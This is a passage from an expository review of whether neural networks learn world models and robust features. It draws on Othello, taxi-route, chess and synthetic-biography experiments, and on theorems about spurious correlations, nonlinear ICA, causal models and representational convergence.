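Here *L* is the probe's error relative to *B′*, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers also receive unedited information about the old board. If the network uses the edited features, its predictions should match the legal moves on *B′*. The edit cut the average number of wrong predictions from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 positions that can occur in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach.

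This is strong evidence that the board features affect the moves. But *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites investigations showing that the network also uses brittle rules of thumb. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time and found that the random-games network's top prediction depended almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal. The championship network's prediction also depended on many other squares, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

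### Merging and separating taxi routes

A model can make mostly legal predictions and still have a poor world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

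Their tests use longer sequences of moves. Two situations are different if some sequence of moves is legal from one but not from the other. A network with a good world model should therefore allow the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same situation, and different ones after routes that lead to different situations.

They applied this to taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". One set of routes used the shortest paths. Another used shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic, and the last used random walks. The tests work as follows:

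- For merging, take two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. Generate 30 continuations with the network after one route, and check that it gives every turn a probability above 1% after the other. A single failure gives that pair a score of 0.
- For separating, take two routes that reach different situations. Recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the network accepts after one route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the network's own distinguishing continuations that really do distinguish the two.

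Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello networks.

| Training data | Sequences | Merging | Separating: precision | Separating: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | 112,000 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
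| Random Othello | 20 million | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three taxi networks almost always predicted a legal next turn, and a linear probe identified the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths also found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

Without detours, 99% of that network's routes were valid. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, this fell to 69%, and with 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters of its turns. In Othello, when they replaced 10% of moves, 5% of the championship network's games were valid, compared with 97% of the random-games network's.

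The likely reason is that efficient routes give a network an easier way to predict the next turn. An origin and a destination usually determine the whole shortest path, so the network can predict turns well using patterns that hold along such paths. In a random walk, the next turn is largely unpredictable, so a network reduces its loss mainly by learning which turns are legal at the current intersection. Similarly, a network reduces its loss on random Othello games by learning the full set of legal moves, and on championship games by predicting what an expert would play.

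### Does the random-walk network have a map?

Even the random-walk network failed half of the merging tests. Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the network's routes between 6,400 pairs of places. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east and streets that would have to pass over others. A map drawn from real routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, looked much more like Manhattan.

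In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute the conclusion that the network lacks a coherent map. They found a direction inside the network for each intersection. To test whether the network also represents streets, they inserted one intersection's direction, gave the network a turn and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. The direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets and was in the top five for 93.3%.

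Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network mostly fails because it loses track of its position. The 4,516 directions that represent intersections overlap heavily, with 90% of their variation in 244 dimensions. When the signal for the current position is weak, another intersection can interfere with it. This happens most on long trips that are still far from their destination, which are rare in training but more common in the tests. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the merging test, the researchers could still read the correct shared intersection after both routes. Moving the destination further away lowered the merging score from 0.983 to 0.167, although the position at the end of the starting routes remained readable in 99.8% of cases.

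A low merging score doesn't show that the network lacks a map, but it does show that the network can't use one reliably, which matters for giving directions. Unfamiliar trips may not fully explain the problem, since Vafa and colleagues drew similarly incoherent maps from trips chosen in the same way as the training trips.

The network also tends to represent intersections that allow the same turns with similar directions, so confusing two of them often does no immediate harm. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) likewise reports that Othello networks tend to group positions by their legal next moves. The training task rewards this kind of grouping, though a person drawing a map would not group intersections this way.

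The merging score depends on the training method as well as the choice of routes. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer has direct access to every earlier item, so it doesn't have to summarise the past in a single state. They trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next item, and report gains on tests of world modelling. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) raised the merging score on the taxi data by training networks to predict several turns at once.

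### Random play or simply more data?

An obvious weakness of the Othello comparison is that the random set contained about 178 times as many games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this comparison that a model recovers the structure of the world only as far as its data require. That may be right, but the larger number of games alone could have produced the same contrast.

For illegal moves, it probably did. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on 20,000 games of each type. Without prior language training, all seven made fewer errors on championship games. GPT-2's error was 17.7% on championship games and 26.8% on random ones. Its error was still 10.4% after training on 2 million random games, compared with 5.6% after training on the full championship set of about 113,000. However, they tested each network on its own kind of game, and expert games visit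 a narrower range of positions. It would be fairer to train networks on 112,000 games of each type and compare their merging scores and responses to detours.

The taxi study gives better evidence that the kind of data matters. The set with simulated traffic had more than ten times as many routes as the plain shortest-path set, and the network trained on it was much larger (1.5 billion weights against 89 million), yet its merging and separating scores were about as poor. The random-walk set had only three times as many routes as the simulated-traffic set, and its network was the same size, but the separating scores rose to nearly 1. A threshold between 31 and 91 million routes could also explain this, but it would be quite a coincidence.

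The tests favour random data to some extent. Vafa and colleagues built the test routes from random walks, and a network trained on shortest paths can correctly give a legal but wasteful turn a probability below 1%. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, criticise this kind of threshold as arbitrary. They instead trained networks on chess games, played against them, and counted the games in which a network chose an illegal move.

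With 500,000 games of each type, which network made illegal moves in fewer games depended on the opponent. Against random moves, the network trained on random games eventually made an illegal move in 95.4% of games, and the one trained on high-quality games did so in 82.3%. When the opponent played the moves to which the network itself assigned the highest probability, the network trained on random games did better, with an illegal move in 41.9% of games compared with 51.3%. The size of the training set had a clearer effect, as increasing the number of random games to 10 million lowered the rate against random moves from 95.4% to 67.3%.

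A network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess looked much sounder, failing in only 10.7% of games against random moves when the games began with openings from its training data. When they began with 60 random moves, it failed in 49.5%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network appeared sound because it stayed in familiar positions, where it assigns high probability to a few good moves. This supports the worry about expert data, but the network still failed less often than the one trained on 10 million random games. Random games are evidently not always better training data, at least when the test is whether the network's highest-ranked move is legal.

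They also found that probes for the chessboard had little connection with the networks' moves. The two studies may disagree partly because these probes read only the last layer, whereas Li and colleagues edited several layers from the middle onwards.

### One biography or five

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) controlled the amount of data more strictly. The researchers invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Each person had a six-sentence biography stating these facts, with about 50 possible wordings for each sentence. The researchers trained a transformer on all the biographies, then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

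| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Every network trained for 80,000 steps, enough to process each person's biography about 540 times if there was one version, or each version about 108 times if there were five. Using five versions raised accuracy tenfold without adding facts or training steps. A larger network that processed single biographies 1,350 times each could reproduce them almost perfectly but still answered hardly any of the test questions correctly.

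To find out what had changed in the network, Allen-Zhu and Li stopped it partway through a biography and used a probe to try to predict the person's employer from its last layer. When the training data had one biography per person, the probe's accuracy was about 2%, close to guessing, until just before the text named the employer. With five reworded and reordered versions per person, its accuracy was 99.9% before the text had stated any of the six facts. The accuracy of another probe, which was given only the person's name, closely tracked the network's accuracy on questions.

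The network trained on single biographies had memorised the employer but tied it to the wrong cue. When the facts always come in the same order, the birth date and birthplace come before the employer. These two facts have about 13 million combinations, enough to identify nearly everyone, so the network can learn "born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton, therefore works at Meta". A question that gives only the name lacks that cue. Reordering the facts makes the cue unreliable, because the employer may come first, with only the name before it. Rewording similarly makes exact phrases less useful. With five wordings in a fixed order, the probe could read the employer at the start only 5.5% of the time, so order seems to matter more than wording for this fact.

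Putting each person's facts in a single random order made the results worse, even though the order varied across the 100,000 people. Each person's employer still came after one fixed set of facts, which the network could memorise. Variation helped when it was between descriptions of the same person.

Later work broadly supports this. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of biographies and describes varied wording as crucial for gaining knowledge rather than memorising. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, find in a simplified model that seeing each fact in more wordings helps, but that the questions used in later training must cover enough of the ways the network learned the facts. This gets harder as the total number of wordings grows.

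A network can also learn to answer questions about people without seeing varied biographies of them. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the network correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though it had been trained on only one version of each biography. In another experiment, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five reworded and reordered biographies each, and accuracy for people with a single randomly ordered biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The network had apparently learned to attach facts to names in general. Adding text from Wikipedia and books, which covers far more subjects, did not have this effect.

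## Theorems on when varied data fixes the features

Rewording and reordering the biographies helped because a cue that had always accompanied the right answer no longer did so reliably. Several theorems give conditions under which varied data must have this effect. The basic idea appears in an example small enough that we can list every rule a network could learn.

### Two cues and four rules

Suppose a network sorts pictures of toys into classes A and B. In the training data, every A is a red square and every B is a blue circle, so shape and colour both predict the label perfectly. Two shapes and two colours allow four combinations, but the data contains only two of them. Four rules fit it without error:

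| Picture | A if square | A if red | A if square and red | A if square or red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square (in the data) | A | A | A | A |
| Blue circle (in the data) | B | B | B | B |
| Blue square (missing) | A | B | B | A |
| Red circle (missing) | B | A | B | A |

All four rules label every red square and blue circle correctly, so a million more of these pictures would not favour any rule over the others. Which rule the network learns therefore depends on its own biases. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) points out that gradient-based training will probably pick the simplest rule that fits. A rule based on colour is usually simpler than one based on shape.

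Now suppose shape is the right cue and the two cues conflict in a share ε of the pictures. Half of these conflicting pictures are blue squares and half are red circles. The shape rule still makes no errors. The colour rule is wrong on every conflicting picture, so its error is ε. The "and" rule is wrong on blue squares and the "or" rule on red circles, so each has an error of ε/2. In 1,000 pictures with 2% conflicts, the colour rule makes 20 mistakes and the "and" and "or" rules make 10 each.

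If all the conflicting pictures were blue squares, the "or" rule would make no mistakes either, so the data would still not single out the shape rule. New data has to differ from the old in enough separate ways, and all the theorems below require this in some form.

Sample size matters when the source of the data contains some conflicts. If 1% of pictures are conflicts, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 500 has a 0.7% chance. If the source contains no conflicts, as with CoinRun levels that always put the coin at the end, a sample of any size will contain none.

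Unlabelled pictures can at least expose the rival rules. Pagliardini and colleagues train one network as usual, then train a second to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled pictures from elsewhere. For each of these pictures, the second network pays a penalty of

−log(*p*₁(A) *p*₂(B) + *p*₁(B) *p*₂(A))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two networks' probabilities. If both networks are 90% sure that a blue square is a B, the penalty is 1.71. If the second network is instead 90% sure that it is an A, the penalty falls to 0.20. A second network that disagrees with the colour rule on blue squares and on red circles has to follow shape. But the disagreement doesn't reveal which network is right, so somebody still has to label a few of the conflicting pictures.

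### More samples or more varied environments

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, extend this reasoning to many noisy features. Their data comes from several environments, which could be different hospitals or different camera sites. Some features have the same relation to the label *y* everywhere. The spurious features follow the label to an extent μₑ that depends on the environment *e*:

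*x*_spurious = μₑ *y* + noise

If μₑ is the same in every environment, no amount of data can separate the stable features from the spurious ones. Otherwise, the difficulty depends on a number γ, which measures how far the environments differ in their spurious features. Under some further conditions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

*k*(*d* − *k*) / (*E*γ²)

for *d* features, of which *k* are stable, and *E* environments. Making the environments six times as different therefore cuts the requirement by a factor of 36. Doubling the number of environments, without making them more different, halves the number of examples needed from each but leaves the total unchanged.

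The experiments on synthetic data normally used four environments and 20 features, four of which were stable. The score is the share of the stable features that a method found.

| What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity γ, from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Examples per environment, from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Number of stable features, from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
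| Ratio of signal to noise, from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Picking four of the 20 features at random would score 0.20 on average, so at low diversity the method apparently did no better than chance. The table shows that diversity and sample size are separate bottlenecks. It doesn't show that diversity matters more in general, because the rows start from different scores and extra examples could add at most 0.30.

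The experiment doesn't directly test the formula, because the formula assumes that the environments vary every combination of spurious features, which takes at least 17 environments when there are 16 such features. The experiment had only four, so the method must have relied on the simpler structure of the synthetic data, in which each feature was either stable or spurious.

Zhou and colleagues raised diversity from 0 to 0.8 in a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, where colour is the shortcut. Accuracy on the worst-affected group of images rose from 54% to 76% with ordinary training, and from 61% to 84% with a method designed to find stable features. Raising diversity therefore added 22 or 23 percentage points, much more than the 7 or 8 gained by switching methods.

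Training can miss the right features even when the data is diverse enough to determine them. On some of the synthetic problems, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as a search through every possible set of features. Zhou and colleagues also prove that in some cases no fast method can succeed with a feasible number of examples, even though the data determines the answer. The proof assumes that a related search problem is hard, which has not been proved.

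### Recovering hidden causes

So far the network has been given its features and only has to choose among them. A network that receives pixels has to construct its features first. Research on independent component analysis (ICA) examines when this is possible. ICA assumes that a few independent hidden variables, such as a lamp's position and an object's size, produced the data, and the goal is to recover those variables.

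If the hidden variables can combine in any nonlinear way, the data alone cannot identify them. Suppose *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution. Then (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same distribution. A network that learned these mixtures could reproduce the data perfectly, so even unlimited data would not rule them out.

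Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that the problem becomes solvable if the learner also observes an auxiliary variable *u*, such as a class label or the time of a recording. In their model, *n* hidden variables *z* produce each observation through an unknown function:

*x* = *f*(*z*) + noise

For any given value of *u*, the hidden variables are independent, and each has a distribution that depends on *u*:

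*p*(*z* | *u*) = ∏ᵢ [*Qᵢ*(*zᵢ*) / *Zᵢ*(*u*)] exp(Σⱼ *Tᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*) λᵢⱼ(*u*))

The *k* functions *Tᵢⱼ* determine which aspects of variable *i* can change. For a bell curve whose mean and variance both change, they are *z* and *z*², so *k* is 2. The numbers λᵢⱼ(*u*) are the settings for condition *u*, *Qᵢ* is a fixed baseline, and *Zᵢ* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The theorem has four assumptions:

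- The function *f* never gives the same output for two different sets of hidden values.
- The noise doesn't wipe out any part of the signal. (Formally, its characteristic function is zero almost nowhere.)
- The functions *Tᵢⱼ* are differentiable almost everywhere, and on no region is one of them a combination of the others.
- There are *nk* + 1 conditions *u*₀, *u*₁, … for which the *nk* vectors λ(*uₗ*) − λ(*u*₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the rest.

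The last assumption concerns diversity. Ten hidden variables whose means and variances both change require at least 21 conditions, and 20 of these must differ from the first in linearly independent ways. For example, two hidden variables might have one setting each, under the conditions *u* = 1, 2 and 3. If the settings are *u* and *u*², the differences from the first condition are (1, 3) and (2, 8), which are linearly independent. If both settings equal *u*, the differences are (1, 1) and (2, 2), which point in the same direction, and adding more conditions of this kind would not help.

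Now suppose two models, (*f*, *T*, λ) and (*f̃*, *T̃*, λ̃), both match the distribution of the data exactly in every condition. The theorem states that they must be related by

*T*(*f*⁻¹(*x*)) = *A* *T̃*(*f̃*⁻¹(*x*)) + *c*

where *A* is an invertible matrix and *c* is a constant vector. The proof removes the noise, then takes the logarithm of each model's probabilities. Some terms depend only on *x* and are the same in every condition, so subtracting the equation for *u*₀ from the others cancels them. This leaves *nk* linear equations, and the independent differences make them solvable.

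The matrix *A* can still mix all the hidden variables together. Two further theorems rule this out in most cases. If *k* is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, each recovered variable depends on exactly one true variable, though the variables may be reordered and rescaled. The same holds for *k* = 1 if the functions *T* both rise and fall. But if the hidden variables follow normal distributions whose means change while their variances stay fixed, the rotated mixtures remain possible however many conditions there are.

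Khemakhem and colleagues tested this on five hidden variables with 40 conditions and 1,000 samples per condition. The variables their network learned had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three similar networks that did not use *u* in this way failed to recover them. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, and it covers only continuous data, so it doesn't directly apply to text. In the published version, Khemakhem and colleagues claimed to cover discrete data too, but they found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

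### Identified but not nameable

"Identified" means that every model that fits the data perfectly must contain the same variables, up to the permitted changes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that people will understand those variables. If one of the hidden variables is a blend of humidity and camera angle that has no name, the theorem guarantees that the network will recover that blend. If only the first theorem's conditions hold, each recovered variable may be a mixture of all the true ones, and a person inspecting them one at a time might not recognize any of them.

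Features can also be nameable without being identified. In the toy example, anybody could name a colour detector or a shape detector, but the data did not determine which one the network would use. The identifiability theorems therefore support part of the argument for the diversity hypothesis by showing how varied data can force different networks towards the same features. They don't show that people would recognise those features, unless people happen to divide the world into the same independent causes.

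### Robust agents and causal models

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that an agent already copes with many changes to its environment, and conclude that it must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model records which variables influence which others and how strongly. An agent can use it to predict the effect of an intervention, such as forcing a variable to take a certain value.

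In this set-up, the agent observes some of the environment's variables and makes one decision, which earns a reward. The shifts are interventions that apply a fixed change to a variable, such as setting it to 0 or adding 3, and random mixtures of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred. If it makes the best decision under every such shift, its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the reward. If its regret (its shortfall from the best possible expected reward) is at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

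The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether *Y* is 0 or 1, and we want to know the probability *r* that *Y* = 1 when we force another variable, *X*, to be 0. Suppose also that the agent guesses 1.

1. Mix two interventions. With probability *q*, force only *X* to be 0. Otherwise, force *Y* to be 0 as well.
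2. The chance that *Y* = 1 is now *qr*, so the best guess changes when *qr* = 0.5.
3. Lower *q* until the agent switches to guessing 0. If it switches at *q* = 0.625, then *r* = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.
4. Repeat this with *X* forced to be 1. If the switch now comes at 0.833, the probability is 0.6, so *X* influences *Y*.

The full proof applies this method to the variables that directly affect the reward, then to their causes, and so on. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With a regret of up to 0.02, this agent could switch anywhere between about 0.613 and 0.638, which would put *r* between 0.78 and 0.82.

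The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the reward. This is true of a classifier but not of a game agent that runs and jumps, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. The theorem also assumes that no single policy is best in every environment, and it excludes some finely balanced environments in which a variable has no effect on the best decision.

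The required set of shifts is very large because it includes changes to every variable in the environment, even those the agent can't see. No game agent in the experiments above came close to passing a test on all of these shifts. The theorem also doesn't show that training on varied data will produce a robust agent. An agent can't learn the causal links from training data that doesn't contain enough information to determine them.

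The result is indirect evidence about features. An agent "has learned" a causal model in the sense that someone could reconstruct the model from its decisions. The network might store that information in separate, readable features or spread it across thousands of units. The variables in the reconstructed model have names only because the person reconstructing it chose them beforehand.

### Why many tasks might lead to one representation

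Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They also propose that larger networks and more diverse data and tasks drive this convergence.

Their main argument about diversity is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. If *Sᵢ* is the set of representations good enough for task *i*, a network that performs *N* tasks needs a representation in the intersection of *S*₁, *S*₂, …, *S*_N. Adding a task can never enlarge this intersection, but it may not shrink it either. In the toy example, a second task in which shape and colour still agree would not eliminate any of the four rules.

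Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove a more exact version. An agent receives noisy observations that depend on *D* hidden numbers, and answers yes-or-no questions, each about whether a weighted sum of those numbers exceeds some threshold. If there are at least *D* questions, their weights point in *D* independent directions, and the agent gives the correct probability for every answer, it must encode an estimate of every hidden number. With the usual kind of output function, a linear probe can read the estimates.

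This works because an ideal agent's confidence depends on how far its estimate is from the threshold. If the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent that is 84% sure an object's size exceeds a threshold has an estimate about 0.1 above it. Enough such distances, in enough directions, determine all the hidden numbers. Without noise, every answer would be a certain yes or no and would contain no information about distance.

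Vafidis and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why networks often arrive at concepts that people can interpret. With many random questions, the theorem guarantees that the hidden numbers lie along directions at right angles. But if size and ripeness lie at right angles, so do (size + ripeness) and (size − ripeness), suitably scaled. The right angles alone therefore don't explain why a network, or a person, would treat size and ripeness as the basic features.

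Huh and colleagues' own mathematical argument has the same gap. They consider networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. In an idealised world, the dot product of two observations' representations comes to equal

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

plus a constant. If two events occur together four times as often as chance would predict, this is log 4, or about 1.39, whether the network sees the events as pictures or reads about them. The argument requires every picture and every sentence to preserve all the information about an event, which real captions don't do. And even if it held exactly, rotating all the representations would leave every dot product unchanged. Two networks could agree perfectly by this measure while one had far fewer nameable units, like the rotated version of AlexNet.

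Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks can produce the same outputs from different internal representations, but expect a bias towards simplicity to favour one of them. Networks do have this bias, but the simplest solution can be a shortcut, such as sorting toys by colour.

### How much convergence is there?

The evidence for convergence comes from comparing which inputs different networks represent as similar. Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks represented images more alike. They also gave vision networks pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions, then counted how many nearest neighbours each picture-caption pair shared across the two networks. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten.

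Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that network size alone can inflate such similarity scores. Two unrelated sets of random numbers still show some similarity by chance, and for measures that compare overall structure, this chance similarity grows with the number of units. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so their best match is higher even when nothing is shared.

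To correct for both effects, they shuffle the captions so that each belongs to the wrong picture, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

max(0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ))

where *s* is the original score. If *s* is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the corrected score is 0.17.

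They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Chance overlap on the nearest-neighbour measure is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so a score of 0.16 is weak agreement but well above chance. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. They describe this as refining the hypothesis rather than refuting it.

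The cause of the remaining agreement is less clear. More capable models are usually larger and have trained on more data, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of diversity from those of size and amount of training. The choice of test items also matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models and their capacity are unlikely to fully explain the similarity, since a representation also depends on the input. It adds that researchers don't yet agree on what the shared representation is supposed to be.
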